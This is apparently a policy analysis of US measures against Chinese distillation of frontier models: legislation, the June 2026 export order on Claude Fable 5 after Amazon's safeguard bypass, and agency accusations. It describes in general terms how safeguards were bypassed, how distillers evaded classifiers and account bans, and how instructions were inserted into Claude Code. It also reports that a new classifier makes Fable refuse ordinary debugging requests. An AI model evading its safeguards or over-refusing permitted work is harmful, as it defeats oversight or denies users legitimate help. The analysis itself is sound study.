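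The Entity List provision requires the committee to vote on organisations identified through the routine monitoring that follows the assessment, which covers only attacks that occur after the assessment is complete. If Commerce took the full 180 days for the assessment, only 30 would remain before the deadline for the vote. Read literally, the bill therefore requires no vote on DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax for anything they did before the assessment ended, or on any organisation for a campaign that began on day 211. Huizenga may have wanted to give distillers a chance to stop, or the drafting may be careless. The committee can still list any of these companies under its existing powers.

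The sanctions clause does cover organisations named in the original assessment. Under it, the President "may" use the 1977 emergency powers law to block all their property under American jurisdiction. He can already do this after declaring a national emergency and, unlike some sanctions laws, the bill doesn't waive that condition. The clause's effect would be mostly political, because a President who did nothing after a federal department had formally identified a company as an attacker would have to explain why.

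### Why competitors hesitate to share what they know

The confidential channel would connect each developer to Commerce but not to the other developers, even though they are the ones who can close accounts. Developers exchange indicators of extraction separately, through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. An indicator can be as simple as a payment card that appears on forty accounts.

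Antitrust law makes the companies careful about this. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing information is not illegal in itself, but courts are suspicious when a few large competitors exchange details about customers, prices or volumes, because such details help them coordinate. Courts are harsher still on agreements to refuse to deal with someone, particularly a rival, and the companies accused of extraction are both customers and rivals.

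Suppose Anthropic tells OpenAI about the forty accounts with one card, and OpenAI searches its own logs and bans whatever it finds. That should be safe under antitrust law, because OpenAI made its own decision based on technical information. Now suppose the two companies and Google agreed not to serve Chinese-owned subsidiaries in Singapore, where their policies currently differ. None of them would risk losing that business to the other two, and the agreement would look like a boycott. Most real exchanges fall between these cases. A detailed description of a suspicious customer can easily reveal how much that customer buys, so a lawyer who has to approve the message will probably cut it down or delay it. That caution is rational because losing an antitrust case means paying three times the damage.

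Cybersecurity companies had the same problem, and the proposed remedy copies the government's response. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, issued a joint statement on sharing information about cyber threats. They explained that such information is usually technical and differs from information about prices or business plans, and that properly designed sharing is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Without action by Congress, the agencies could issue a similar statement on extraction, specifying which indicators developers may exchange and warning them against agreeing on whom to serve. But such a statement would only describe how the agencies intend to enforce the law, and would not stop a private company from suing.

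The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers firmer protection. It exempts companies from antitrust liability when they share indicators of cyber threats or help one another counter those threats, though price-fixing and boycotts remain illegal. Developers cannot be sure that the Act covers extraction. It defines a threat as something that could harm the security of an information system or the data in it, and a distiller who pays for answers leaves Claude working as before. The Act also excludes conduct that only violates a consumer's terms of service. Developers have a decent argument that this exclusion does not apply, because API customers agree to commercial terms, and using forged identities and stolen cards goes well beyond a breach of terms. Congress could remove the doubt by adding extraction to the definition of a threat.

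Huizenga's June text contains no antitrust exemption, although Anthropic asked for clearer guidance that month. The omission is strange in a bill meant to help developers defend themselves. An exemption would need tight limits, since these companies also want to stop Chinese competitors from undercutting them. It would pose little danger to competition if it covered only technical indicators and each company still had to decide for itself whom to ban.

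### Arguments for and against the bill

The best argument for the bill is that it would require someone other than the victims to examine the evidence. As Just Security concedes, the record until then consisted of the victims' statements. Commerce could compare several developers' logs and check them against intelligence that no company has. It could find that one company's count of extraction includes a lot of ordinary resale, or that two developers attributed the same accounts to different laboratories. The required estimate of economic and security consequences is even more valuable, because officials would have to ask how much the extracted answers improved Chinese models.

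The rigour of the assessment would depend on what the companies hand over. Their participation is voluntary, and the bill gives Commerce no new power to demand logs. The department must also consult academic experts and other companies, but it need not hear from the accused. It could end up just summarising the briefings it receives, much as the House committee on China did with OpenAI's testimony in 2025. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring a developer that wants an attacker listed to let government analysts inspect the underlying traffic.

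FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group linked to the think tank FDD, endorsed the bill for a different reason. It argues that China uses distillation to get around the chip controls, and that the bill would close this loophole. That overstates what the bill would do, because nothing in it would stop a proxy service from opening another account. The bill would make the consequences of being caught worse, which matters to Alibaba because it has foreign customers and shareholders, but matters much less to a small laboratory that does all its business in China.

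Cloud providers have a practical reason to object, because they would have to work out which customers were secretly buying on behalf of a sanctioned laboratory. The bill's penalties apply to people who violate the sanctions, not to extraction itself, and a company can be civilly liable under the 1977 law even if it did not know whom it was serving. The American firm that hosted one of the false accounts could therefore be fined, while the distiller in Hangzhou would be largely out of reach. Cloud companies already screen for other sanctioned parties, but those parties seldom control tens of thousands of accounts under other people's names.

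Another objection is to the word "theft". Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, grants that extraction has real implications for national security but calls the question of who owns the data in AI systems "fraught". Anthropic's terms give customers ownership of the outputs, so a customer who trains on them breaks a contract, which is not what most people mean by stealing. The bill avoids this problem by protecting contractual rights as well as intellectual property. A private company could therefore edit its terms of service to widen what the US government treats as an attack. The bill limits this power by requiring that the terms specifically prohibit training, but the company can still decide which customers get an exception.

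### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill 43–0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which still lists passage by the full House as pending. Unanimity in committee was fairly easy to reach, since the bill orders a study and makes every penalty discretionary.

In June Huizenga tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which carries many unrelated measures because Congress has passed it every year for more than half a century. The attempt seems to have failed in the House. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists a floor amendment from him on sharing missile technology with Australia and Britain, but not this one. The House passed the defence bill on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiated between the two chambers on 8 December.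 The June proposal would have given the model theft bill its own division, but none of the nine divisions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) carries its name. A shorter provision could still be in the division called "Other Matters".

The House defense bill did add three bills on chip exports, the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The AI Overwatch Act would bar Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed was Tim Scott, one of the two senators to whom Anthropic had written about Alibaba in June. Members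 of both parties had wanted tighter chip controls long before that letter, so Scott's role does not show that the letter caused the bills to be added. Of the measures Anthropic asked for, tighter chip controls were the closest to passing Congress and the least specific to extraction.

In October, members of both parties introduced a narrower bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on countering distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). One sponsor argued that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that extraction rewards stealing over innovation. Kratsios's April commitments and the duties in Huizenga's bill also included guidance.

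## The order that cut foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, while Congress was still considering penalties for foreign distillers, the Commerce Department used its export powers to order Anthropic, an American developer, to keep its two newest models from all foreigners, including many who live in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, down for everyone. The order came after one of Anthropic's largest investors told the government about a weakness in Fable's safeguards.

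### The launch and Amazon's warning

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, and its classifiers blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for selected organisations to find and fix flaws in their own software.

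Officials were already uneasy about Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 member organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One addition was a South Korean telecoms company the administration suspected of ties to China. Other outlets suggested it was SK Telecom, which denied any such link. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If that is right, Amazon's warning gave officials a reason to do something some of them already wanted.

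Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells Claude through its cloud service. Within days of the launch, Amazon researchers found a way round Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to speak to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

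Much of this story relies on anonymous sources. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) collects several competing versions, and *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), a Reuters report in Arab News, adds another. The table separates the claims.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers got round Fable's safeguards, and officials learned of their report | Anthropic, publicly, on 30 June |
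| Jassy told Bessent about it on 11 June | Two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon |
| Other technology leaders also raised concerns | One unnamed person, speaking to Reuters |
| The government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model | One unnamed source, quoted by Politico |
| A group linked to China had already used the bypass | Unnamed sources, quoted by Semafor |

Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. If the claim about a Chinese group were true, it would matter most, because officials would have been responding to actual misuse. But Semafor could not determine what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

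### The letter and the shutdown

On Friday 12 June, officials told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that officials gave the company 90 minutes and had not warned it earlier that the government saw a security threat. Senior White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them. David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Amodei reportedly argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow.

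Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. According to the Bloomberg report *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), it required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before supplying either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The Commerce Department grants such licences case by case. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. By ten that night both models were offline, though Anthropic's older models stayed available.

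Bloomberg wrote that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters, in a report the Miami Herald carried as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), wrote that he cited the risk of use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Both reporters had seen the letter. Their accounts probably differ because Lutnick named a legal category of risk but gave no facts to show that it applied.

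Officials also gave different accounts of what would end the restriction. Sacks wrote that the models could return once Anthropic fixed the safeguards. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own security.

Anthropic and the government were already in a dispute before the June order. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a label Anthropic is contesting in court. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the order, but Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, made the denial harder to believe by celebrating the order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. Dean Ball, a former member of the administration, could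 not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about security.

### How serious the finding was

The government had some grounds for alarm. Anthropic had repeatedly described the hacking skills of its Mythos-class models as too dangerous for general release, and a good enough bypass would have made those skills available to anyone with a Fable account. On 10 June Anthropic also sent White House officials its letter about Alibaba's false accounts, which gave them new reason to doubt that Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers would keep Chinese users out. No published report links that letter to the order.

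Anthropic disputed the finding on the evening of the shutdown. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that it had seen the technique expose a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. The government had given the company only verbal evidence.

After two weeks of work with officials and Amazon, Anthropic disclosed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which the company's first statement had not mentioned. But three weaker models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, also found the flaws in Amazon's report, and every model Anthropic tested could write the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. If these results are correct, a Chinese company's model already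 had the capability that the order was meant to keep from Chinese military intelligence.

Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had a strong interest in that result. The comparison also covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable, and a skilled attacker might have got more with the same method. Anthropic responds that the bypass unlocked only one kind of behaviour, and that nobody had found a universal bypass that unlocked hacking in general. Testers from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours looking for one before the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the US government had then approved Fable's release.

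Later events also suggest that the finding was minor. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, and Commerce withdrew the order. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws. On Anthropic's own evidence, the new classifier therefore hinders hackers very little, but it inconveniences programmers because Fable now refuses ordinary debugging requests more often. According to Anthropic, testers at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

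Anthropic's statements about Mythos would have made it easy to defend a short pause while CAISI reproduced Amazon's result, but an indefinite worldwide licence requirement imposed a day after Jassy's reported call is much harder to justify.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which binds one company immediately without a general rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department has fairly regularly sent such letters about chips and chip-making equipment for specific customers in China, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

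The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence in listed countries, such as China and Russia. Lutnick's order, however, covered all countries.

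A larger difficulty is that both grounds concern exports, and foreign use of a hosted model had not generally counted as an export because the weights never leave the server. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

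The order reached people inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports". If a company in San Francisco shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India. A "foreign person" is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's own employees. The rule applies most clearly to staff who work directly with the weights. But *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that shutting out foreign employees could have removed some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards.

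The rule applies to an ordinary user only if Claude's answers "release" the model's technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls that reading "a considerable stretch", because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS said in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology and that potential access to it is not enough.

The same essay suggests Commerce might argue that if a foreign laboratory can reproduce a model's abilities by collecting its answers, a process called distillation, then access amounts to release. The department could cite Anthropic's complaints about Chinese laboratories as evidence. A company that reports extraction to get its competitors restricted could therefore help the government restrict the company's own foreign sales. The essay says the argument would probably fail. The deemed-export rule exempts object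 code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The White House had also conceded in April that distilled models do not match the original's full performance.

Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, was more sympathetic to the government, calling its authority "plausible". Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could include an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon. To justify a ban on all foreign use, however, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters let too many such answers through. Rozenshtein wrote before Bloomberg published the letter, in which, according to the Harvard essay, Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan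 that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published code as protected speech. The government has a good case for controlling the weights, but its argument for controlling every prompt sent by a foreigner looks weak.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The case ended without a ruling because Legion dropped it once access returned, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, notes in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Four members of the House, two from each party, also sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the notice procedure in the 2018 Act, what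 evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

### How the order ended

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if officials cared mainly about who the users were.

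On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments by Anthropic that Lutnick cited: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to inform the government of malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". He set no criteria for doing so and promised no hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane, a law firm, had represented Legion against the government, but its complaint about the missing criteria follows from the terms it quotes.

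Before the third commitment, Anthropic had presented its reports on distillation and on GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, as voluntary. After it, the government could restrict two of Anthropic's best products if the company failed to report malicious activity. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) describes the duty as covering activity that involves those two models, and it is unclear whether distillation would count. Anthropic separately promised to give government partners its threat intelligence reports before publication. If it kept that promise, officials read its September report on misuse and extraction before outsiders could check it.

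Anthropic also agreed to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to help test them, and provide computing power for government research. Officials would have struggled to get some of this through a voluntary system. Anthropic had its own reasons to agree, since it was preparing to go public and investors would not have liked a product that the government could switch off overnight.

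### What developers may learn from it

When Anthropic complained about distillation, it asked the government to act against its competitors, and the complaint did it little harm. Reporting on its own model can harm a developer much more. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same risk because they were less capable than Mythos. The public knew about Mythos's abilities largely because Anthropic had advertised them and held the model back in April. A developer that had said less about its model's hacking ability might have kept selling it. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage laboratories from being open with the government.

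Nothing in the procedure would have stopped a company from using a security report to hurt a rival. Anthropic had 90 minutes, by its own account, and no written evidence to answer. A competitor that found a real but trivial bypass could gain several weeks in which its rival's customers had to look for another supplier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout, although Anthropic says that model could find the same flaws. Amazon's report is a poor example of this tactic, because Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic did badly, it told Anthropic about the finding, and Jassy reportedly stressed that every leading laboratory's models worried him.

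The opposite problem is just as likely. A partner that expects a report to shut down a product it sells may mention a weakness quietly to the developer instead, or not look for one. Amazon's employees joked that their company had "snitched". Many outside testers work for a developer's partners or customers, and they are useful because they find weaknesses before attackers do.

To reduce both problems, Anthropic has proposed a common scale for scoring bypasses, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Testers would score each bypass on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many tasks it unlocks, how little effort an attack requires, and how easily others could learn the technique. Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. The scale would give officials a better basis for decisions than a phone call,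 but developers have an interest in low scores, so a body like CAISI should do the scoring.

Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block a model, and Amodei had argued for such a power days before the order. He wanted it used when an outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Lutnick's order used that kind of power, but without a published assessment or that protection.

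### The effect on allies

Anthropic already refused to sell to China, so the foreign customers who lost access were mostly in countries friendly to the United States. The order also applied to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards. Al Carns, a member of the British parliament, said that British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using the model. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. The partial release of 26 June went to US organisations, so it did little for these users. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos for its international partners, who wanted it for defence.

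Politicians took the order as a warning about depending on foreign AI. "It is never a good idea to have one option," said Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, as quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. The concern predated the order, as the European Union had begun a programme to reduce its reliance on foreign technology earlier that month, but the order gave the programme's advocates a strong example.

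The alternatives are limited. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some purposes, since users can run open-weight ones themselves, but that no other country was close to the United States in data centres or chips. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July test in which the British institute and CAISI had several models attack a simulated company network. Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model, completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. Testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary customers.

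Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control, and keep open-weight models in reserve. The order was meant to keep American capabilities from China, but it gave American allies a reason to rely on open-weight models from Moonshot, a Chinese company that Anthropic accuses of building its models partly on Claude's answers.

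### Government control of access since June

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation on new models and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding which models it covered, and provided for up to 30 days of government access before a release. But companies now had to consider what might happen if they declined. An official told Axios that any future model above the Mythos threshold would have to go through the government first. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in late June, it limited the model to approved customers at the government's request. OpenAI called this a short-term step and told the government that such reviews were not sustainable.

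In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access that covers foreign companies' use of advanced chips and servers in overseas data centres. The announcement does not mention access to a hosted model such as Claude. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) likewise describes licence requirements for computing power and hardware. The rule therefore did not settle the legal question. Commerce could send another developer a letter like Anthropic's, and that developer would have no published standard for judging whether its model was at risk.

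## The US government's own accusations and China's reply

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused no company by name in his April memo on extraction, but on 22 July 2026 he accused Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models. In a post on X quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026), he wrote that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" in developing Kimi K3, Moonshot's new model. He added that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

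Moonshot had unveiled K3 six days earlier, promising performance close to that of Claude Fable 5. Gordon (2026), in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, likened the launch to that of R1, the DeepSeek model that had alarmed investors in January 2025. OpenAI first complained about R1 nine days after its release. A rival's launch is a natural reason to search the logs, although accusations made so soon after one may also look suspicious.

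Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, which the Treasury, unlike Kratsios's office, can impose. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) said senior US officials were promising investigations and possible sanctions over the alleged theft of intellectual property.

AI researchers objected that officials had shown no evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic may have been one source of the government's information. Three weeks before the post, it had promised to tell officials about malicious activity as part of the deal that ended the export order on Fable. But Anthropic could hardly have seen an internal platform at Moonshot in its own logs, so either someone inferred the platform from the traffic or the government had another source.

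### What Moonshot could have done with Fable in nineteen days

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, took it offline on the night of 12 June and restored it on 1 July. Before K3 launched on 16 July, customers could therefore use Fable 5 on 19 calendar days, 4 in June and 15 in July.

Randy Xia of Moonshot replied to Kratsios that training a new frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record. Xia counted from 1 July and left out the four days in June. MOFCOM made a similar argument on 27 July, accusing US officials of ignoring how close together the Chinese and American models had appeared.

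This is a good argument against the claim that K3 is a copy of Fable, but Kratsios made a weaker claim. A developer can add another model's answers near the end of training, and that can be quick. Anthropic counted over 23 million exchanges between Moonshot and all of Anthropic's models from May to July, or about 250,000 a day. If Moonshot had sent that many a day to Fable, it would have collected a million in the four June days. At 2,000 tokens each (a guess), that is 2 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained the base version of V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in under two months, and at that speed one pass over 2 billion takes about ten minutes. K3 is larger and this kind of training is less efficient, but it would probably still take only hours or days.

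There could also have been time for reinforcement learning, which takes longer. DeepSeek says it trained R1 from its base model in about four days on 512 chips. Moonshot could have had Fable write programming tasks in June and used them throughout the shutdown, because K3 would have attempted them on Moonshot's own hardware. Moonshot could not have used Fable to grade the attempts during those weeks, because Fable would have had to be online.

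Moonshot could not have built K3's base model with Fable's help. Pre-training a model that size takes much longer than 19 days, so it must have been finished or well advanced when Fable first appeared. Answers collected in the second week of July would also have been of little use, because a developer needs time to test a model before releasing it.

Fable's safeguards would also have hindered distillation. Lawfare explains that Fable passed prompts related to distillation to an older model, Opus 4.8. A careless distiller would have received Opus's answers instead of Fable's. Moonshot would have had to write prompts that the safeguards did not recognise. This is possible because a request to fix a program looks the same whoever sends it.

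K3's quality doesn't settle the matter either. In its announcement, quoted in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, Moonshot admitted "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That fits Kratsios's earlier description of distilled models as good on selected benchmarks and worse overall, but it also fits any model whose developer has concentrated on benchmarks. Given the dates, Fable could have improved K3 late in its development but could not be the main reason K3 is good.

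### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September, the NSA (the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI made a much broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six companies, adding the Shanghai developer StepFun and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) to the four that Anthropic had accused by June. The table summarises the charges, including details of Z.ai's aims from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

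| Company | Period | US models it used | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Reasoning, agents' functions, legal and other writing, for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | 18, including GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 | Software engineering, mathematics, reinforcement learning |
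| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Several Claude models and GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service dialogue, creation of images and characters, for Qwen |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models, and the programming tool Claude Code | Reasoning and software engineering, for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Nine Claude and GPT models | Coding and agents' functions, for Step 4 |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

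The agencies describe the system that supplies the companies with model access, as well as the individual campaigns. They say the companies send requests through the developers' own APIs, cloud providers and resellers that strip out identifying metadata, and switch routes automatically when a developer blocks one. The companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams. SecureWorld reports that StepFun spread its sessions over a pool of employee accounts. MiniMax inserted instructions into Claude Code saying that it was a MiniMax product.

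Much of this is more specific than anything the government had published before, although the totals are vague. The agencies write of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" since late 2024. In its report of the same week, Anthropic counted about 186 million exchanges from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek between May and July alone. At 2,000 tokens each, that would be about 370 billion tokens. The advisory does not confirm Anthropic's numbers. The agencies may have counted only what they could connect to training, whereas Anthropic's totals probably include requests that Chinese companies relayed for their own customers, or the agencies may just have chosen a safe phrase.

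### Checking the DeepSeek list against the calendar

In DeepSeek's profile, the agencies write that the company distilled the 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Outsiders can partly check this against the release dates, which were December 2024 for V3 and 20 January 2025 for R1. DeepSeek later updated both models under similar names, so "R1" and "V3" in the table could include the updated versions.

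| US model on the list | When the public could first use it | First DeepSeek version it could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3 and R1 as first released |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3 and R1 as first released |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324 (March 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Flash Preview | April 2025 | R1-0528 (May 2025) |
| "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", if these are GPT-4.1 mini and nano | April 2025 | R1-0528 |
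| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, with six days to spare |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | Early August 2025 | V3.1, with about two weeks to spare |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o certainly existed when DeepSeek trained the version of R1 that caused the market panic. OpenAI never sold a model called "GPT-4 Mini". If the agencies meant GPT-4o mini, which came out in July 2024, the number rises to three. The other nine could have contributed only to later versions. Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August 2025, which is late for "mid-2025", and Sonnet 4.5 is well outside the period.

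The agencies may have combined an early campaign with a later one and kept the early dates. This would be poor editing rather than a false accusation, and DeepSeek may well have used all 12 models by the end of 2025. But the mistake makes the claim that interests most people look stronger, because a reader who sees 12 American models listed as sources for "R1 and V3" will naturally think of the R1 of January 2025. SecureWorld repeated the list without questioning the dates.

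The most important model missing from the agencies' list is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model and the obvious teacher model for R1. GPT-4 and GPT-4o answer without a long reasoning trace, so their outputs could have improved R1's ordinary writing and knowledge much more than the long reasoning that made it famous. The agencies say DeepSeek was seeking reasoning capabilities, but the models they list were poor sources of those capabilities for the original R1. The list therefore adds little to OpenAI's own accusation about how DeepSeek built it.

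Other profiles have similar problems. The 18 models listed for Moonshot include both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", Google's nickname for the same model. They also include GPT-3, whose original versions OpenAI withdrew in January 2024, long before the campaign's stated start. The agencies may have meant GPT-3.5 or o3. Google released Gemini 3 Pro about three weeks after MiniMax released M2, so MiniMax can only have used it for a later version, such as M2.1.

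The agencies also say the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave as the cost of training V3 is misleading because it leaves out the "true cost" of distilled data. SecureWorld notes that the agencies cite only DeepSeek's own report and offer no accounting of their own. DeepSeek's report already states that the figure covers the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments, including those on data, though many journalists ignored this caveat.

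Buying the data would not have changed the figure much either. In late 2024, OpenAI's list price for GPT-4o output was $10 per million tokens, so ten billion tokens would have cost $100,000, or less than 2 percent of $5.6 million. The agencies presumably mean what American companies had spent developing the models that produced the answers. That is a reasonable point about who paid for the progress, but the cost of training a model does not normally include a supplier's research budget.

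### Where the agencies got their information

Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Its licence lets anyone train other models on its answers. Moonshot did not need a false account to use it and did not break any geographical rule. OpenAI left the model's reasoning traces visible, so there was no hidden reasoning to extract. The model therefore does not belong on a list of "restricted proprietary" capabilities that Chinese companies took.

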